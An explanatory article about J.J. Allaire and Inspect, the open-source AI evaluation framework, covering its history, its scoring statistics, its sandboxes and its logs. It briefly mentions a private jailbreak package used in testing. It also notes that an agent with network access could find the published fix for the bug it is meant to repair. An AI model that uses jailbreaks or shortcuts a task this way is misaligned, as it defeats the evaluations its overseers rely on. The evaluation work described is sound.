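# J.J. Allaire and Inspect, the open-source framework for AI evaluations

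## Allaire's career and the creation of Inspect

J.J. Allaire is an American software developer who has spent three decades making tools for writing software, documents and data analyses. He created ColdFusion, an early system for building websites on top of databases, and founded RStudio, now called Posit, which makes free statistics software. In 2024 he began leading the development of Inspect, a free program for testing AI models, at the UK government's AI Safety Institute. He also co-founded Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that now develops Inspect with the institute.

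Allaire's career in programming tools is relevant to AI testing because testing a model requires software that asks it questions, collects and grades the answers, and keeps a record. When every laboratory writes its own software, two laboratories can report different scores for the same model on the same questions, and an outsider will struggle to find out why.

### Evaluations, benchmarks and frameworks

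An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves, ending in a score or a finding. Some evaluations put questions to the model and check its answers. Others give it a task, such as exploring a practice computer system to find a hidden string of text (a "capture the flag" exercise), and check whether it succeeded. A benchmark is a published evaluation with fixed questions or tasks that people use to compare models. One example is SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

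Inspect is an evaluation framework, which is software that runs tests of AI models. A tester can use it to run SimpleQA or a private test. Inspect Evals is a separately maintained collection of evaluations written to run on Inspect. The AI Security Institute's *Inspect* documentation gives the number of ready-made evaluations as over 200. The difference between the framework and the evaluations matters when judging results, because a well-built framework will run a badly designed benchmark as smoothly as a good one.

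The AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) is the UK government body that tests frontier models, the most capable models at any given time. Hamel Husain (2025) writes in *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals* that it runs thousands of evaluations on them. On 14 February 2025 it became the AI Security Institute, keeping the same abbreviation.

### From ColdFusion to Windows Live Writer

Allaire graduated from Macalester College in Minnesota in 1991. In 1995 he created ColdFusion and founded Allaire Corporation in Minneapolis, with his brother Jeremy on the founding team. Many web pages at the time were fixed files. To show information that changed, such as a price list, a site needed a program that fetched the data from a database and generated the page. ColdFusion let people put the database query in the page itself, using a tag similar to those in HTML. The server ran the query and filled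 in the results before sending the page to the visitor. People who could write web pages but didn't know a lower-level programming language could now build sites that used live data.

The company moved to Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 1996. Allaire was its chairman and chief executive until he hired David Orfao to run it and became executive vice president for products. The company went public on the NASDAQ in January 1999, and its rival Macromedia bought it in early 2001 for about $360 million. Adobe bought Macromedia in 2005 and has continued to develop and sell ColdFusion.

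In 2002 Allaire co-founded Onfolio with Adam Berrey and Charles Teague. Its product, released in 2004, helped people do research on the web and publish what they found. Microsoft bought Onfolio in 2006. At Microsoft, Allaire created Windows Live Writer, a program for writing and publishing blog posts, first released in 2007. Microsoft discontinued it in 2015, but an open-source version, Open Live Writer, continued. Allaire and Teague also co-founded FitNow with Paul DiCristina in 2008 and created Lose It!, a weight-loss app.

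### RStudio and analyses that can be run again

R is a free programming language for statistics. RStudio, which Allaire started as an open-source project and turned into a company in 2009, is an editor where analysts can write and run R code, view data and charts, and find errors in one program. The company gave the editor away and sold other products to organisations that wanted to use such software at scale. In *RStudio, PBC*, Allaire (2020) argued that everyone gains when research tools are free and open. He listed reproducibility first among the benefits, ahead of the spread of knowledge and the removal of cost barriers.

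A result is reproducible when other people can obtain it again, within a stated margin of error, from the published code and settings. Ordinary office habits make this harder. For example, an analyst computes an average in one program, pastes it into a report in another, and later corrects the data. The report still shows the old average, and there is no record of how the analyst calculated it.

R Markdown, which Allaire worked on from 2013, removes the need to paste results into a report. The author writes prose and code in one plain-text file. A program called knitr runs the code and inserts its output, such as numbers, tables and charts, into the text. Another program, Pandoc, then converts the document into a web page, PDF or Word file. If the data changes, the author can update every result by running the file again. A reader with the file and the data can do the same, and can see which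 line of code produced each number.

Allaire and Teague created Quarto, a successor to R Markdown, in 2021, and the company announced it in July 2022. Quarto supports Python, Julia and JavaScript as well as R. According to Posit's *2024 Annual Report* (2024), most R Markdown documents run in Quarto without changes, and five full-time staff were working on it by May 2024.

An analysis that keeps code and text in one file still relies on packages that other people revise, so it may give a different result, or none, a few years later. Posit addresses this with a separate product that stores dated snapshots of package collections. An analysis that reruns perfectly can still be wrong, but rerunning it gives other people a way to find the mistake.

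RStudio also became a public benefit corporation, a type of for-profit company that writes a public purpose into its charter. In his 2020 post, Allaire complained that companies often have to pursue growth and shareholder returns even against their customers' interests, and he advised users to be wary of the motives of firms that supply essential tools. RStudio was such a firm, and reincorporating it was his remedy. *RStudio is becoming Posit* (Allaire and Wickham, 2022), the post in which he and the company's chief scientist Hadley Wickham explained its new name, dates the reincorporation to 2019. The change became public in January 2020.

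Delaware law requires the directors of such a company to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the stated public benefit. At least every two years, they must report to stockholders on how they have promoted that benefit. Posit's stated benefit is to create free and open-source software for data science, research and technical communication. One of the two purposes it gives for this is to "facilitate collaboration and reproducible research".

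The duty is to weigh the mission against other claims, and it does not set how much money the mission gets. Posit put about 38% of its engineering resources into open-source work in May 2024, by its own count, and had more than 10,000 paying customers. Posit is also certified by B Lab, a nonprofit that scores businesses on their social and environmental conduct. This certification is voluntary and separate from the charter. Posit scored 92.5 in 2023, up from 86.1 in 2019, against a pass mark of 80.

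Inspect can be read as an extension of the same programme to AI, with free tools, open code and results that a stranger can check. This is an interpretation. Allaire mentions neither RStudio nor Quarto in his announcement of Inspect Evals or in the short statement of his motives that accompanied the AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*, where he wrote of a technical foundation on which governments, researchers and labs could collaborate. The parallel is also limited, because an R script that computes an average will return the same result each time it is run on the same data, while a language model can answer the same question differently twice in a row, so a test of one needs more than saved code to be reproducible.

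### UK AISI and the release of May 2024

Allaire joined UK AISI in 2024 as a staff engineer and led the development of Inspect there. From 2018 to 2020, he had worked on packages that let R users call Python code and on R versions of TensorFlow and Keras, two Python libraries for building neural networks.

Husain, who had Allaire as a guest lecturer in a course on testing language models, describes Allaire's time at UK AISI as a sabbatical. The dates fit that description. Allaire signed Posit's annual report as chief executive on 29 May 2024, less than three weeks after Inspect became public, so he had not left the company to build the framework.

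Allaire and the institute have credited Inspect differently over time. In *Announcing Inspect Evals* (November 2024), Allaire signed as "Technical Staff" and attributed the framework to the institute. In the later Playbook announcement, he wrote that he had created the framework, and the institute gave his title as creator of Inspect. The two accounts are compatible, since he led the work on a government project as a member of staff.

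The UK's AI Safety Institute released Inspect to the public on 10 May 2024. In *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024), the government described Inspect as a software library that lets testers assess specific capabilities of a model, such as core knowledge, reasoning and autonomous capabilities, and produce a score. It expected users to range from start-ups and academics to AI developers and foreign governments, and the code was free to use under an open-source licence. According to the government, this was the first time a state-backed body had led the development of an AI safety testing platform and released it for wider use. The announcement credited "some of the UK's leading AI minds" but did not name Allaire or any other engineer.

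Michelle Donelan, then the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, approved Inspect's release and treated it as proof of British leadership in AI safety. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, argued that successful joint work on safety testing needs a shared and accessible approach to evaluations, and that Inspect might become a "building block" for other countries' safety institutes, research organisations and universities. He hoped they would adapt the code and build on it as well as run their own tests with it.

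Hogarth also said that GPT-NeoX, Pythia and OLMo had inspired the decision. The developers of these language models publish the training data, the code for training and evaluation, the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and copies of the model saved partway through training, so researchers can study how the model came to behave as it does. Hogarth called Inspect the institute's effort to "contribute back" to that community. Inspect is a narrower kind of contribution, since it lets people examine models but doesn't make the models themselves open. A tester can run it on a commercial system whose weights and training data remain secret.

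The government predicted that the release would allow a consistent approach to safety evaluations around the world, though nobody could have had evidence for that on the day of publication. Ministers also promised that the institute would then work with the prime minister's office and the Incubator for AI, a government technology team, to bring together AI specialists who would develop and test more open-source safety tools.

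### Meridian Labs

Posit's page *JJ Allaire* lists him as Founder and Executive Chairman. He no longer runs the company day to day as chief executive. In the Playbook announcement, the AI Security Institute identifies him by a newer affiliation, as a founder at Meridian Labs.

Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, calls Meridian Labs "an AI evaluation nonprofit" and has transferred development of Petri, a set of tools for testing how models behave, to it. Posit sells products to support its free software, and its charter requires directors to balance the company's mission against its owners' returns. A nonprofit has no shareholders to pay, but it still needs funding.

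The AI Security Institute credits Meridian with Inspect Scout, which analyses transcripts (the step-by-step records of what a model wrote and did), and Inspect Viz, which draws interactive charts of results. Meridian also supplies one of Inspect's sandboxes, which are isolated environments where a model's code can run without affecting the host machine. Meridian's sandbox runs on the servers of Modal, a cloud computing company.

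PyPI, the public index from which programmers install Python packages, lists 15 projects on its *JJ Allaire* page. Besides Inspect, they include Inspect Flow, for research organisations that run evaluations at scale, and Inspect SWE, which supplies software engineering agents. An agent is a model that works through a task in several steps, using tools such as a command line or a browser. The page lists packages that Allaire helps publish, but doesn't show how much of each he wrote.

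Inspect is still partly a government project. Anthropic lists it among the tools of the nonprofit Meridian Labs, but in the current documentation the AI Security Institute names itself and Meridian as joint developers. The documentation is still on the institute's website, and the recommended citation lists only the institute as author.

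## Allaire's case for shared and open evaluation tools

Allaire wanted the people who test AI models to share their tools instead of each building their own. He gave his reasons for Inspect in his November 2024 announcement of Inspect Evals, a 2025 guest lecture and a short 2026 statement. He had argued for open tools at greater length while he ran RStudio. In those years he also spoke about language models, which he was less willing to see released openly.

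### His statements about Inspect

In the November 2024 announcement, Allaire described benchmarks as "siloed" inside many organisations. Each tended to write its own version of any benchmark it wanted to run. This duplicated work, left the code without peer review, and meant that people ran fewer evaluations than they wanted to. He also complained that testers lacked shared standards of measurement. Agent benchmarks were especially slow to set up. SWE-bench, for example, tests whether a model can fix reported problems in real software projects, so a tester has to prepare a working copy of each project first. With Inspect Evals, a tester could run SWE-bench against any model with a single command. Allaire presented the collection as a first step and invited others to add to it.

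In the 2025 lecture, Allaire emphasized reproducibility more. According to Husain, Inspect was created to make evaluations easier to reproduce, especially large ones on frontier models, by providing common tools and a simple way to run almost any benchmark. Most of this account is Husain's paraphrase, but he quotes Allaire on the project's limits. Inspect has almost all the same tools as LangChain, a popular library for building applications on language models, but Allaire said he didn't want to steer people towards using them for anything besides evaluations.

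The 2026 statement about a shared technical foundation for governments, researchers and labs accompanied the Engineering Playbook, a guide to the UK AI Security Institute's testing methods and infrastructure. In its own text, the institute made the more practical argument that serious testing also requires somewhere to run untrusted code, a way to audit calls to model providers, and computers to host models. It said that every team that attempts such testing builds much of this from scratch and rarely documents what it did.

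### His earlier argument for open tools

In a keynote to users of the R language, Allaire (2020) told a story from his time as a graduate student in Madison, Wisconsin. He was working on a study of school vouchers in Milwaukee when a group at Harvard, convinced that the study would reach the wrong conclusions, asked for the data. The Madison team could easily have sent their database, but they printed out all the data and shipped crates of paper so that their critics would have to type it in again.

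Proprietary software can also make an analysis harder to check. Anyone who wants to repeat the work has to buy a licence, and even the original analyst may be unable to repeat it if the vendor goes out of business or withdraws the old version. Allaire concluded that only free and open-source software can assure reproducibility in the long term. He also argued that it protects users when a product changes owner. When Oracle acquired the MySQL database, developers copied the open code and continued it as a separate product, MariaDB. No single vendor can foresee every method a field will need, but users of an open system can add their own.

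Allaire conceded that open projects often lack money and organisation. An employee of Wolfram, which sells the proprietary program Mathematica, had argued that good technical software needs strong leadership, a team that works together for years, and revenue to pay that team. Allaire agreed, but thought an open-source company could supply all three, as RStudio had done with its paid products. Inspect relies on a government institute and a nonprofit, so RStudio's success doesn't show that Inspect's funding will last.

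### Saving work, checking and comparing

In his statements about Inspect, Allaire claims that sharing tools saves work, that open code lets outsiders check it, and that common code makes results comparable. Any of these can be true without the others. Two companies that shared a private framework would save work, but nobody else could check the code. If a lab published its in-house code, anyone could check it, but the lab's scores might still not be comparable with those of a lab that used different code.

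Sharing saves work if testers have similar needs and can adapt a common tool with less effort than writing their own. Sandboxes for agents are a good candidate because many testers need them and they are hard to build securely. Sharing a short script that asks one model 50 questions would save little work. Someone also has to maintain the common tool, or its users will end up doing the work they had hoped to avoid.

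Anyone can check Inspect's code, but publishing it doesn't ensure that anyone will. To check a particular result, a person also needs the test questions, the settings and the model's answers. Repeating the test requires access to the same version of the model as well. A tester who uses Inspect can keep all of these private.

The hardest claim to support is that shared tools make results comparable. Two testers who both use Inspect can still word their prompts differently, allow different numbers of attempts or run different versions of a benchmark. Chance also affects scores. If a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, the 95% margin of error is about nine percentage points either way, treating the questions as a sample from a larger pool, so a second model that answers 74 correctly may be no better. Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025), in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository*,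 drew on eight months of maintaining Inspect Evals and found that they needed systematic quality control and statistical methods for comparing models, as well as common code.

### The argument about trust

OpenUK, an organisation that promotes open technology in the United Kingdom, published a case study of Inspect credited to Allaire as staff engineer. In *Case study*, Allaire (2024) argues that open source helps to win the confidence of policymakers who may be sceptical of AI. Independent researchers can review the platform's methods and validate its results. Outside contributors also help to shape it, which makes it harder to dismiss as a tool for one organisation's interests. The MIT licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute the code, which makes both the review and the contributions possible.

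The case study refers to the institute in the third person and praises it as a "thought leader", so reading it as an institutional text that Allaire signed is safer than reading it as a record of his personal views. It also claims that collaboration has produced more comprehensive and reliable evaluation frameworks than ones built in isolation, but offers no comparison to support this.

A sceptic can read open code to see how a tester grades an answer, but not to find out whether the tester chose the right questions, or ran other tests and left out the results. People may also distrust a tool because of who controls it. Anthropic had already published the code of Petri when it handed the project to Meridian Labs. According to IT Brief New Zealand, the aim was to keep Petri independent of any single lab, so that the industry and public bodies would see its findings as neutral.

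### His views on language models

Allaire's clearest public remarks on AI risk date from before he joined UK AISI. At a question session in December 2022, which Posit (2023) posted the following month, someone asked him about ChatGPT, then a few weeks old. He said "we're going a little too fast" and was concerned that companies were rushing such products out without thinking through the social, political and economic implications. He also said that ChatGPT's makers didn't fully control it, since users could get round its safeguards.

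In a July podcast interview, Ken's Nearest Neighbors' *Why RStudio is now Posit* (2023), Allaire said he was "a little more cautious" about opening large language models than about opening other software, because a model's ability to produce disinformation at scale "is a weapon". He compared such models to nuclear power plants, whose designs are not open source, and said that dangerous technologies may need some oversight. If GPT-4 hadn't reached that point, he thought later versions probably would.

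The conversation then turned to a congressional hearing on AI and to the ideas of licensing models larger than GPT-4 and having a third party verify that a model can't replicate itself. The transcript was generated automatically and doesn't label the speakers, and the passage partly relays what a witness had said. It is therefore weak evidence that Allaire supported licensing. He has no known public position on any particular AI law or on when AI will reach a given level of ability.

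His caution about models is compatible with his support for open testing tools, since publishing Inspect doesn't release any model.

### The case for in-house tools

A lab with good engineers has strong reasons to write its own framework. It can build only what its tests require, which makes the code easier to understand and faults easier to find. When its researchers need a new feature, they can add it that afternoon. If they use an outside framework, they may have to persuade maintainers who have many other users and different priorities, and who could lose their funding. An open licence lets the lab copy the code and develop its own version, as the MariaDB developers did, but the lab would then have to maintain a framework it hadn't designed by itself.

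Secrecy is another reason. A team that tests whether models can help with biological weapons may not want outsiders to learn what tasks it sets. Even a feature request in a public project can reveal what the team plans to test next.

A shared tool can also spread one mistake to everyone who uses it. Suppose a grading program expects the answer "1000" and wrongly rejects "1,000". If only one lab's private code has this fault, another lab may get a higher score for the same model, and both then have a reason to look for the cause. If both labs use the same faulty program, they get the same wrong score, which looks like confirmation. Shared code has more users who might notice the fault, and one correction can reach them all. But some faults will be found only if someone occasionally writes a separate version and compares the results.

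### Apollo Research's decision

Over about a year, Apollo Research, which works to reduce extreme risks from frontier AI, built a lightweight evaluation framework for its own needs and used it to run tens of thousands of test items across many tasks and models. On 13 November 2024, after trying Inspect internally for three months, it announced that it would retire its framework and build all new evaluations on Inspect.

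Apollo Research gave four arguments for moving to an open-source framework in *Apollo is adopting Inspect*. Testers could work together on common problems, such as secure sandboxes and running tasks at scale. They could also share evaluations more easily. Apollo had found it "quite painful" to rewrite its tests for partners who used other frameworks. Testers might also share expertise more easily if they used the same concepts and could compare code, although Apollo called this speculation. Finally, Apollo believed that the field needs good tools that anyone can use, and wanted to contribute to them.

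Apollo listed four arguments against switching to Inspect. It would have less control over basic design decisions. For example, its own framework prioritized type safety, meaning automatic checks that each part of a program receives the kind of data it expects, and Inspect at that time didn't. A general tool would be more complex than one built for Apollo's purposes, which could slow development and debugging. New features would take longer to arrive because Apollo would have to coordinate with Inspect's maintainers. Moving its existing evaluations could take weeks and introduce new bugs.

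Apollo began the trial sceptical, mainly because of the effort of switching and the loss of control. It then built and ran evaluations on Inspect at scale and met various problems, but none it considered fundamental. Inspect also had features that Apollo's framework lacked, such as web browsing tools and a mode that lets a person approve an agent's actions before it takes them. The trial also eased the worry about slow development. Allaire's team often answered complex questions within minutes or hours, and had many of the features Apollo asked for ready by the next morning. Apollo felt that the team took its design disagreements seriously, and expected it to maintain Inspect for at least a few years.

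Apollo made the decision partly because it expected Inspect to gain features that would have taken Apollo months to build, such as secure sandboxes for agents and tools for evaluations that examine a model's internal workings. The AI Security Institute later quoted Apollo's phrase about months of work without making clear that it referred to expected features. Apollo also thought that Inspect was the obvious tool for the field to settle on, and that the benefits would grow as more organisations adopted it.

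Apollo's decision is good evidence that sharing can save work, because Apollo already had a working framework and tested the alternative before giving up its own. But it announced the decision before it could know whether the move would be worthwhile, and it gave no figures for time saved. The quick replies came from a small project with a keen team, and a later adopter might wait longer. None of Apollo's eight arguments was about whether two organisations would get the same score for the same model, so its decision is little evidence about comparability.

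### Open framework, private tests

If someone publishes a test's questions and answers online, AI developers may include them, deliberately or by accident, in the text they use to train models. A model can then score well by repeating answers from that text. This is a serious objection to publishing tests, but a much weaker one to publishing a framework, because testers can run private questions on public software.

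UK AISI already keeps some of its material private in this way. One example in Allaire's 2025 lecture used an internal package of jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to ignore its safety restrictions. Inspect can load the package during a test without the institute publishing the techniques. This secrecy is limited whichever framework a tester uses, because testing a model that runs on its developer's servers requires sending the questions there.

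The objection applies more directly to Inspect Evals, whose purpose is to share tests. Many of its benchmarks were already public, so including them adds little exposure, but anyone who writes a new test has to decide whether to add it. Jay, the collection's head of technology and standards, suggested in an online comment that test writers ask whether they would be happy for frontier AI companies to train on the test or work to raise their scores on it. The answer might be no for a test of advanced mathematics and yes for one of moral reasoning under uncertainty. Even in the second case, a model that has memorised the answers may not have learned to reason any better, and its score can no longer show whether it has.

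Keeping a test private protects it from this, but also stops most outsiders from finding bad questions or wrong answers in it. One compromise is to show it to a few trusted reviewers. A common framework makes that easier, because a reviewer who already uses Inspect can run the test without first rewriting it, as Apollo had to do for its partners.

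## How Inspect runs and records an evaluation

Inspect users test a model by writing a short Python program, called a task, that combines a dataset of questions, a solver and a scorer. The solver determines how the model produces its answer, and the scorer grades that answer against a target. Inspect runs the task and writes a log. Allaire wanted other people to be able to repeat evaluations, and the log contains most of the information they need to do so.

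### A question-answering task

Suppose a tester wants to know how well a model can name capital cities. The tester puts the questions in a file with two columns. Each row is a sample. Its `input` is a question, such as "What is the capital of Australia?", and its `target` is the right answer, "Canberra". The task itself is short:

```python
from inspect_ai import Task, task
from inspect_ai.dataset import csv_dataset
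from inspect_ai.scorer import match
from inspect_ai.solver import generate, system_message

@task
def capitals():
    return Task(
        dataset=csv_dataset("capitals.csv"),
        solver=[
            system_message("Reply with the city's name only."),
            generate(),
        ],
        scorer=match(),
    )
```

- The four import lines load the parts of Inspect that the task uses.
- `@task` registers the function below it, so that Inspect can find it and run it by name.
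- `def capitals()` names the task, and `return Task(...)` hands Inspect the finished task.
- `csv_dataset` reads the file and makes a sample from each row.
- `system_message` puts a standing instruction at the start of the conversation.
- `generate` sends the conversation to the model and collects the reply.
- `match` marks the reply correct if it ends with the target, ignoring capital letters.

The command `inspect eval capitals.py --model openai/gpt-6-luna` runs the test. In the 2025 lecture that Husain wrote up, Allaire's slides list the solvers under the name `plan`. Current code uses `solver`, although the log still has a `plan` field.

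Inspect passes each sample through the solvers as a `TaskState`, an object that holds the conversation so far, the tools the model may use and its latest output. Each solver takes the state and returns a changed version. For the Australian question, the state begins with a single message. `system_message` adds the instruction, and `generate` adds the model's reply. The tester could add another solver, `self_critique()`, which asks the model to criticise its answer and write a better one. The questions and the scorer would stay the same, but the test would be different because the model would get a second chance at every question.

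The scorer matters just as much. A model that replies "Canberra, in the Australian Capital Territory" is right, but `match` rejects the answer because the target, "Canberra", isn't at the end. The tester can tell `match` to accept the target anywhere in the reply, but then "Not Canberra but Sydney" passes. For numbers, the scorer has an option that removes currency signs and thousands separators. It keeps the percent sign because "60%" is ambiguous, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect_ai.scorer* reference.

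Longer answers need a more flexible scorer, so Inspect can ask a language model, often called a judge, whether an answer agrees with the target. The UK AI Security Institute warns that the model under test grades its own answers unless the tester names another judge. If the judge returns something that Inspect can't read as a grade, Inspect marks the sample as unscored and leaves it out of the average, according to the institute's *Scoring Policy*. For example, if a model gets 140 of 200 questions right and the judge fails to give a readable grade for 10 of the others, the reported accuracy is 140 out of 190, or 74%. It would be 70% if those 10 were marked wrong.

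### What a score of 70% means

Suppose that the capitals test has 200 questions, Inspect scores all of them, and the model answers 140 correctly. Its accuracy is 0.70. Inspect also reports the standard error, which estimates how much the accuracy would typically vary if the tester drew a new set of 200 questions from the same pool:

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 200) ≈ 0.032

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the accuracy, so here it runs from roughly 0.64 to 0.76. If the tester repeated the evaluation many times with new questions, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's true accuracy on the pool.

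This formula works badly for small tests and for scores near 0 or 1. If a model answers 10 out of 10 questions correctly, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the model were certain to keep scoring perfectly. In *Scoring Metrics*, the UK AI Security Institute recommends the Wilson interval instead for right-or-wrong scores. It gives 0.72 to 1 for the perfect score and 0.63 to 0.76 for the 200-question test, where the two methods give nearly the same result.

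The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. Suppose a reading test has 40 passages with five questions on each. A model that misunderstands a passage may get all five wrong, so the 200 answers contain less information than 200 independent ones would. If the model always gets all five right or all five wrong, the test has only 40 independent results and the interval widens to 0.56 to 0.84. Inspect can allow for this with a clustered standard error, but the tester has to specify which questions belong together.

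The interval reflects the choice of questions and chance in the model's single answer to each. It doesn't account for differences in prompt, scorer or model version. If a second tester leaves out the instruction to reply with only the city's name, the model may write full sentences, and `match` may mark many correct answers wrong. The accuracy could then fall far below 0.64 even though the model can name just as many capitals.

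### Testing agents

In a coding evaluation, an agent might have to fix a bug in a small program so that the program passes its tests. The tester can replace `generate()` with `react()`, Inspect's built-in agent, and give it tools for running shell commands and Python code. Inspect sends the model the assignment and a description of the tools. The model might call a tool to run the program's tests. Inspect runs them, adds the output to the conversation and calls the model again. The model then uses the error message to edit a file and reruns the tests. This loop continues until the model submits its work or reaches a limit, and then the scorer checks the program.

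The limits that testers set affect whether a model passes. An example in the AI Security Institute's tutorial allows 30 messages and three submissions, so a model that would need 35 messages to solve the task fails. Testers can also limit time, tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) and cost.

Users can also run each task several times and choose how to combine the results. Suppose a model has an even chance of fixing a bug on each try. Over five independent runs, its average success rate is 0.50, its chance of succeeding at least once is 0.97, and its chance of succeeding every time is 0.03. Inspect can calculate all of these, so anyone who publishes a score has to explain which one it is.

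#### Sandboxes

An agent's commands could delete files or install harmful software, so they usually run in a sandbox. Inspect runs outside the sandbox, calling the model and sending its commands in to be run. The built-in option uses Docker, a program that creates isolated environments called containers from a saved image of files and software. Add-on packages support cloud services and full virtual machines. Each sample gets its own sandbox, so an agent that breaks something in one task can't affect the next.

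Sandboxes also make agent tests easier to repeat, since every tester can start from the same files and programs. But an image label such as `python:3.12-bookworm` may refer to a new image after the publisher releases an update. In *Sandboxing*, the UK AI Security Institute advises testers who want to control such updates to specify the image's digest, a code that identifies one exact version.

Internet access also depends on the configuration. Inspect cuts the container off from the network when it generates the settings automatically. If the tester supplies a custom configuration, Docker allows outbound access unless the tester turns it off. An agent with access might find the published fix for the bug it is supposed to repair. Custom tools need care too, because their code runs outside the sandbox except for the commands they explicitly send into it.

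#### Agents built elsewhere

Many agents run on other software, such as LangChain or Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. If a tester had to rewrite one for Inspect, the new version might behave differently. The agent bridge lets the original run inside an Inspect evaluation by redirecting its model calls.

When a Python agent runs alongside Inspect, the bridge intercepts its model calls directly. When an agent runs in a sandbox, Inspect starts a small relay program there. The agent sends its requests to the relay in the format it would use for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The relay forwards them to the model under test, and Inspect logs the exchange and returns the reply.

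A bridged agent may still perform differently from the same agent in ordinary use. By default, the bridge discards the agent's own settings for temperature (how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words), maximum length and reasoning effort. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Agent Bridge* guide, this is because developers tune these settings for a particular model, which may not be the one under test. The sandbox version of the bridge also sends requests for other models to the model under test unless the tester specifies otherwise. Claude Code, for example, normally uses a smaller model for some background work. Inspect records which model the agent requested, so readers can spot the substitution.

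### Changing models, resuming runs and sharing parts

Inspect supports more than 20 model providers, as well as models that run on the tester's own hardware. The tester can run the same task on another model by changing the name after `--model`, and Inspect translates the messages and tool calls into each provider's format. Otherwise, the tester might need a separate script for each company, and differences between the scripts could be mistaken for differences between the models. Test conditions can still differ, because each provider's default temperature applies unless the tester sets one.

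Large tests often fail partway through because a connection drops or a provider limits the number of requests. If 150 of the 200 capitals questions are complete, the command `inspect eval-retry` can reuse those results and run only the other 50. It writes a new log and keeps the old one. Each sample needs a stable identifier for this to work. If the tester shuffles the questions with other software and gives them no identifiers, Inspect may match old results to the wrong questions. A retry also runs code named in the log, so testers should retry only logs they trust.

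Inspect can automatically retry failures in sets of many evaluations. It can also save an agent's progress at intervals, so that a crash doesn't waste hours of work. But the agent has to support these checkpoints, and the *Checkpointing & resume* guide from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, says most agents don't yet. Resuming also creates a small problem for reproducibility, because if the provider updates the model during the interruption, the final score combines two versions.

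Testers can put solvers, scorers, tools, sandboxes and connections to new providers into ordinary Python packages. Someone repeating a test can then import the original scorer instead of reconstructing it from a paper's description. With Meridian Labs' *Inspect SWE* package, for example, a tester can use Claude Code by writing `solver=claude_code()`.

Inspect had nine releases in the first 20 days of May 2026, according to the release list for the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-ai* (2026). Anyone who wants to repeat an old run closely should therefore install the versions of Inspect and any add-on packages that the run used.

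### The log and the viewer

Inspect writes a log for every task it runs, including failed ones. The log lists the task, model, settings and solvers. For each sample, it contains the input, target, messages, tool calls, model output and score. It also records errors and the number of tokens the model used, so a tester can estimate the cost.

Suppose a second tester runs the capitals test and gets 0.62 instead of 0.70. The two testers can first compare the settings and solvers in their logs. If those match, they can look at the samples with different scores to see whether the model gave different answers or the scorers graded the same answers differently, which they couldn't tell from the final scores alone.

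The second tester can also set up a new run from the first tester's log. The command `inspect log export-config` creates a file with the task, model, solver and other settings. Inspect can start the new run from that file if the tester also has the task's code and questions.

By default, Inspect saves the raw request and response only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that fail, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Log Files* guide. This reduces storage and is usually enough to check that the right information reached the provider. A tester who wants the raw data for every call has to turn that on before the run.

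Logs also track changes. If someone raises a time limit during a run, Inspect can record the new value, who changed it and why. If someone later corrects a score with Inspect's editing function, the log keeps the original score alongside the correction. These records help honest testers explain what they did, but they can't prove that a log is genuine, because whoever writes the file controls everything in it.

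The command `inspect view` opens the logs in a web browser. The viewer shows the overall accuracy and a table of samples with their targets, answers and scores. Clicking on a sample opens the full conversation, including any tool calls and any reasoning the model's provider makes available. A tester can use this to check whether an answer marked wrong was actually wrong, or to find the command where an agent went wrong. Inspect can also turn a folder of logs into a website so that other people can browse the results without installing anything, though publishing the logs this way also publishes the test questions.

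### Inspect Scout

A large agent evaluation can produce thousands of transcripts, too many to read easily in the viewer. Inspect Scout searches them with programs called scanners. A scanner can look for a fixed phrase, such as "command not found", or ask a language model a question about each transcript, such as whether the agent refused the task. In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (2026), which Allaire co-wrote, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues used Scout to investigate unexpectedly low scores. A search for words such as "sorry" found a few refusals but missed others that were worded differently. The team then had a model sort transcripts into four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal, and compared the results with a researcher's own labels. The labels agreed in 99% of 400 samples. The paper names GPT-5 as the scanning model but reports this result for Sonnet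 4, so it is unclear which model the figure describes. The team advises users to validate a scanner again whenever they change its model.

### What no log can fix

A judge model can grade the same answer differently from another judge, or from itself on another day. Testers can isolate this problem by regrading the answers saved in the log, without running the original model again. If one judge accepts 140 of the 200 answers and another accepts 132, the four-percentage-point gap comes entirely from the grading. Testers can also use several judges and have Inspect measure how often they agree. But judges can agree and all be wrong, so someone still has to compare a sample of their grades with careful human grades.

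The randomness in a model's choice of words is harder to remove. Suppose a model always gets 100 of the 200 questions right, always gets 20 wrong, and has an even chance on each of the other 80. Its average accuracy is 0.70, but the accuracy of a single run has a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points. Two runs with identical settings could easily differ by three points. Averaging five runs reduces the standard deviation to about one point but takes five times as many model calls. The log records the answers from each run, but running the evaluation again may produce different ones.

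A provider may also update a model while keeping its name, or withdraw it. Others can still read the old log and regrade its answers, but can't repeat the test on the same model. Testers can avoid this by using a model with published weights and keeping a copy, though many commercial models are available only through their providers.

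## Who uses Inspect, and whether results have become repeatable

A shared framework can make results comparable only among its users. Several organisations that test the most capable AI models rely on Inspect, but they have built different systems around it, and other frameworks remain in use.

### Adopters

Mischa Spiegelmock, a member of METR's technical staff, called Inspect "absolutely central" to METR's evaluations in a statement that the AI Security Institute published with its Engineering Playbook. METR has built an open-source platform on top of Inspect for running evaluations in the cloud, and it contributes code to Inspect. Apollo Research, which gave up its own framework in 2024, also relies on Inspect.

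Anthropic built Petri, its tool for testing how models behave, to run on Inspect. Before Anthropic gave the tool away, users started a test with the command `inspect eval petri/audit`, as Petri's documentation shows. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The company may run its other tests, such as coding benchmarks, on different software.

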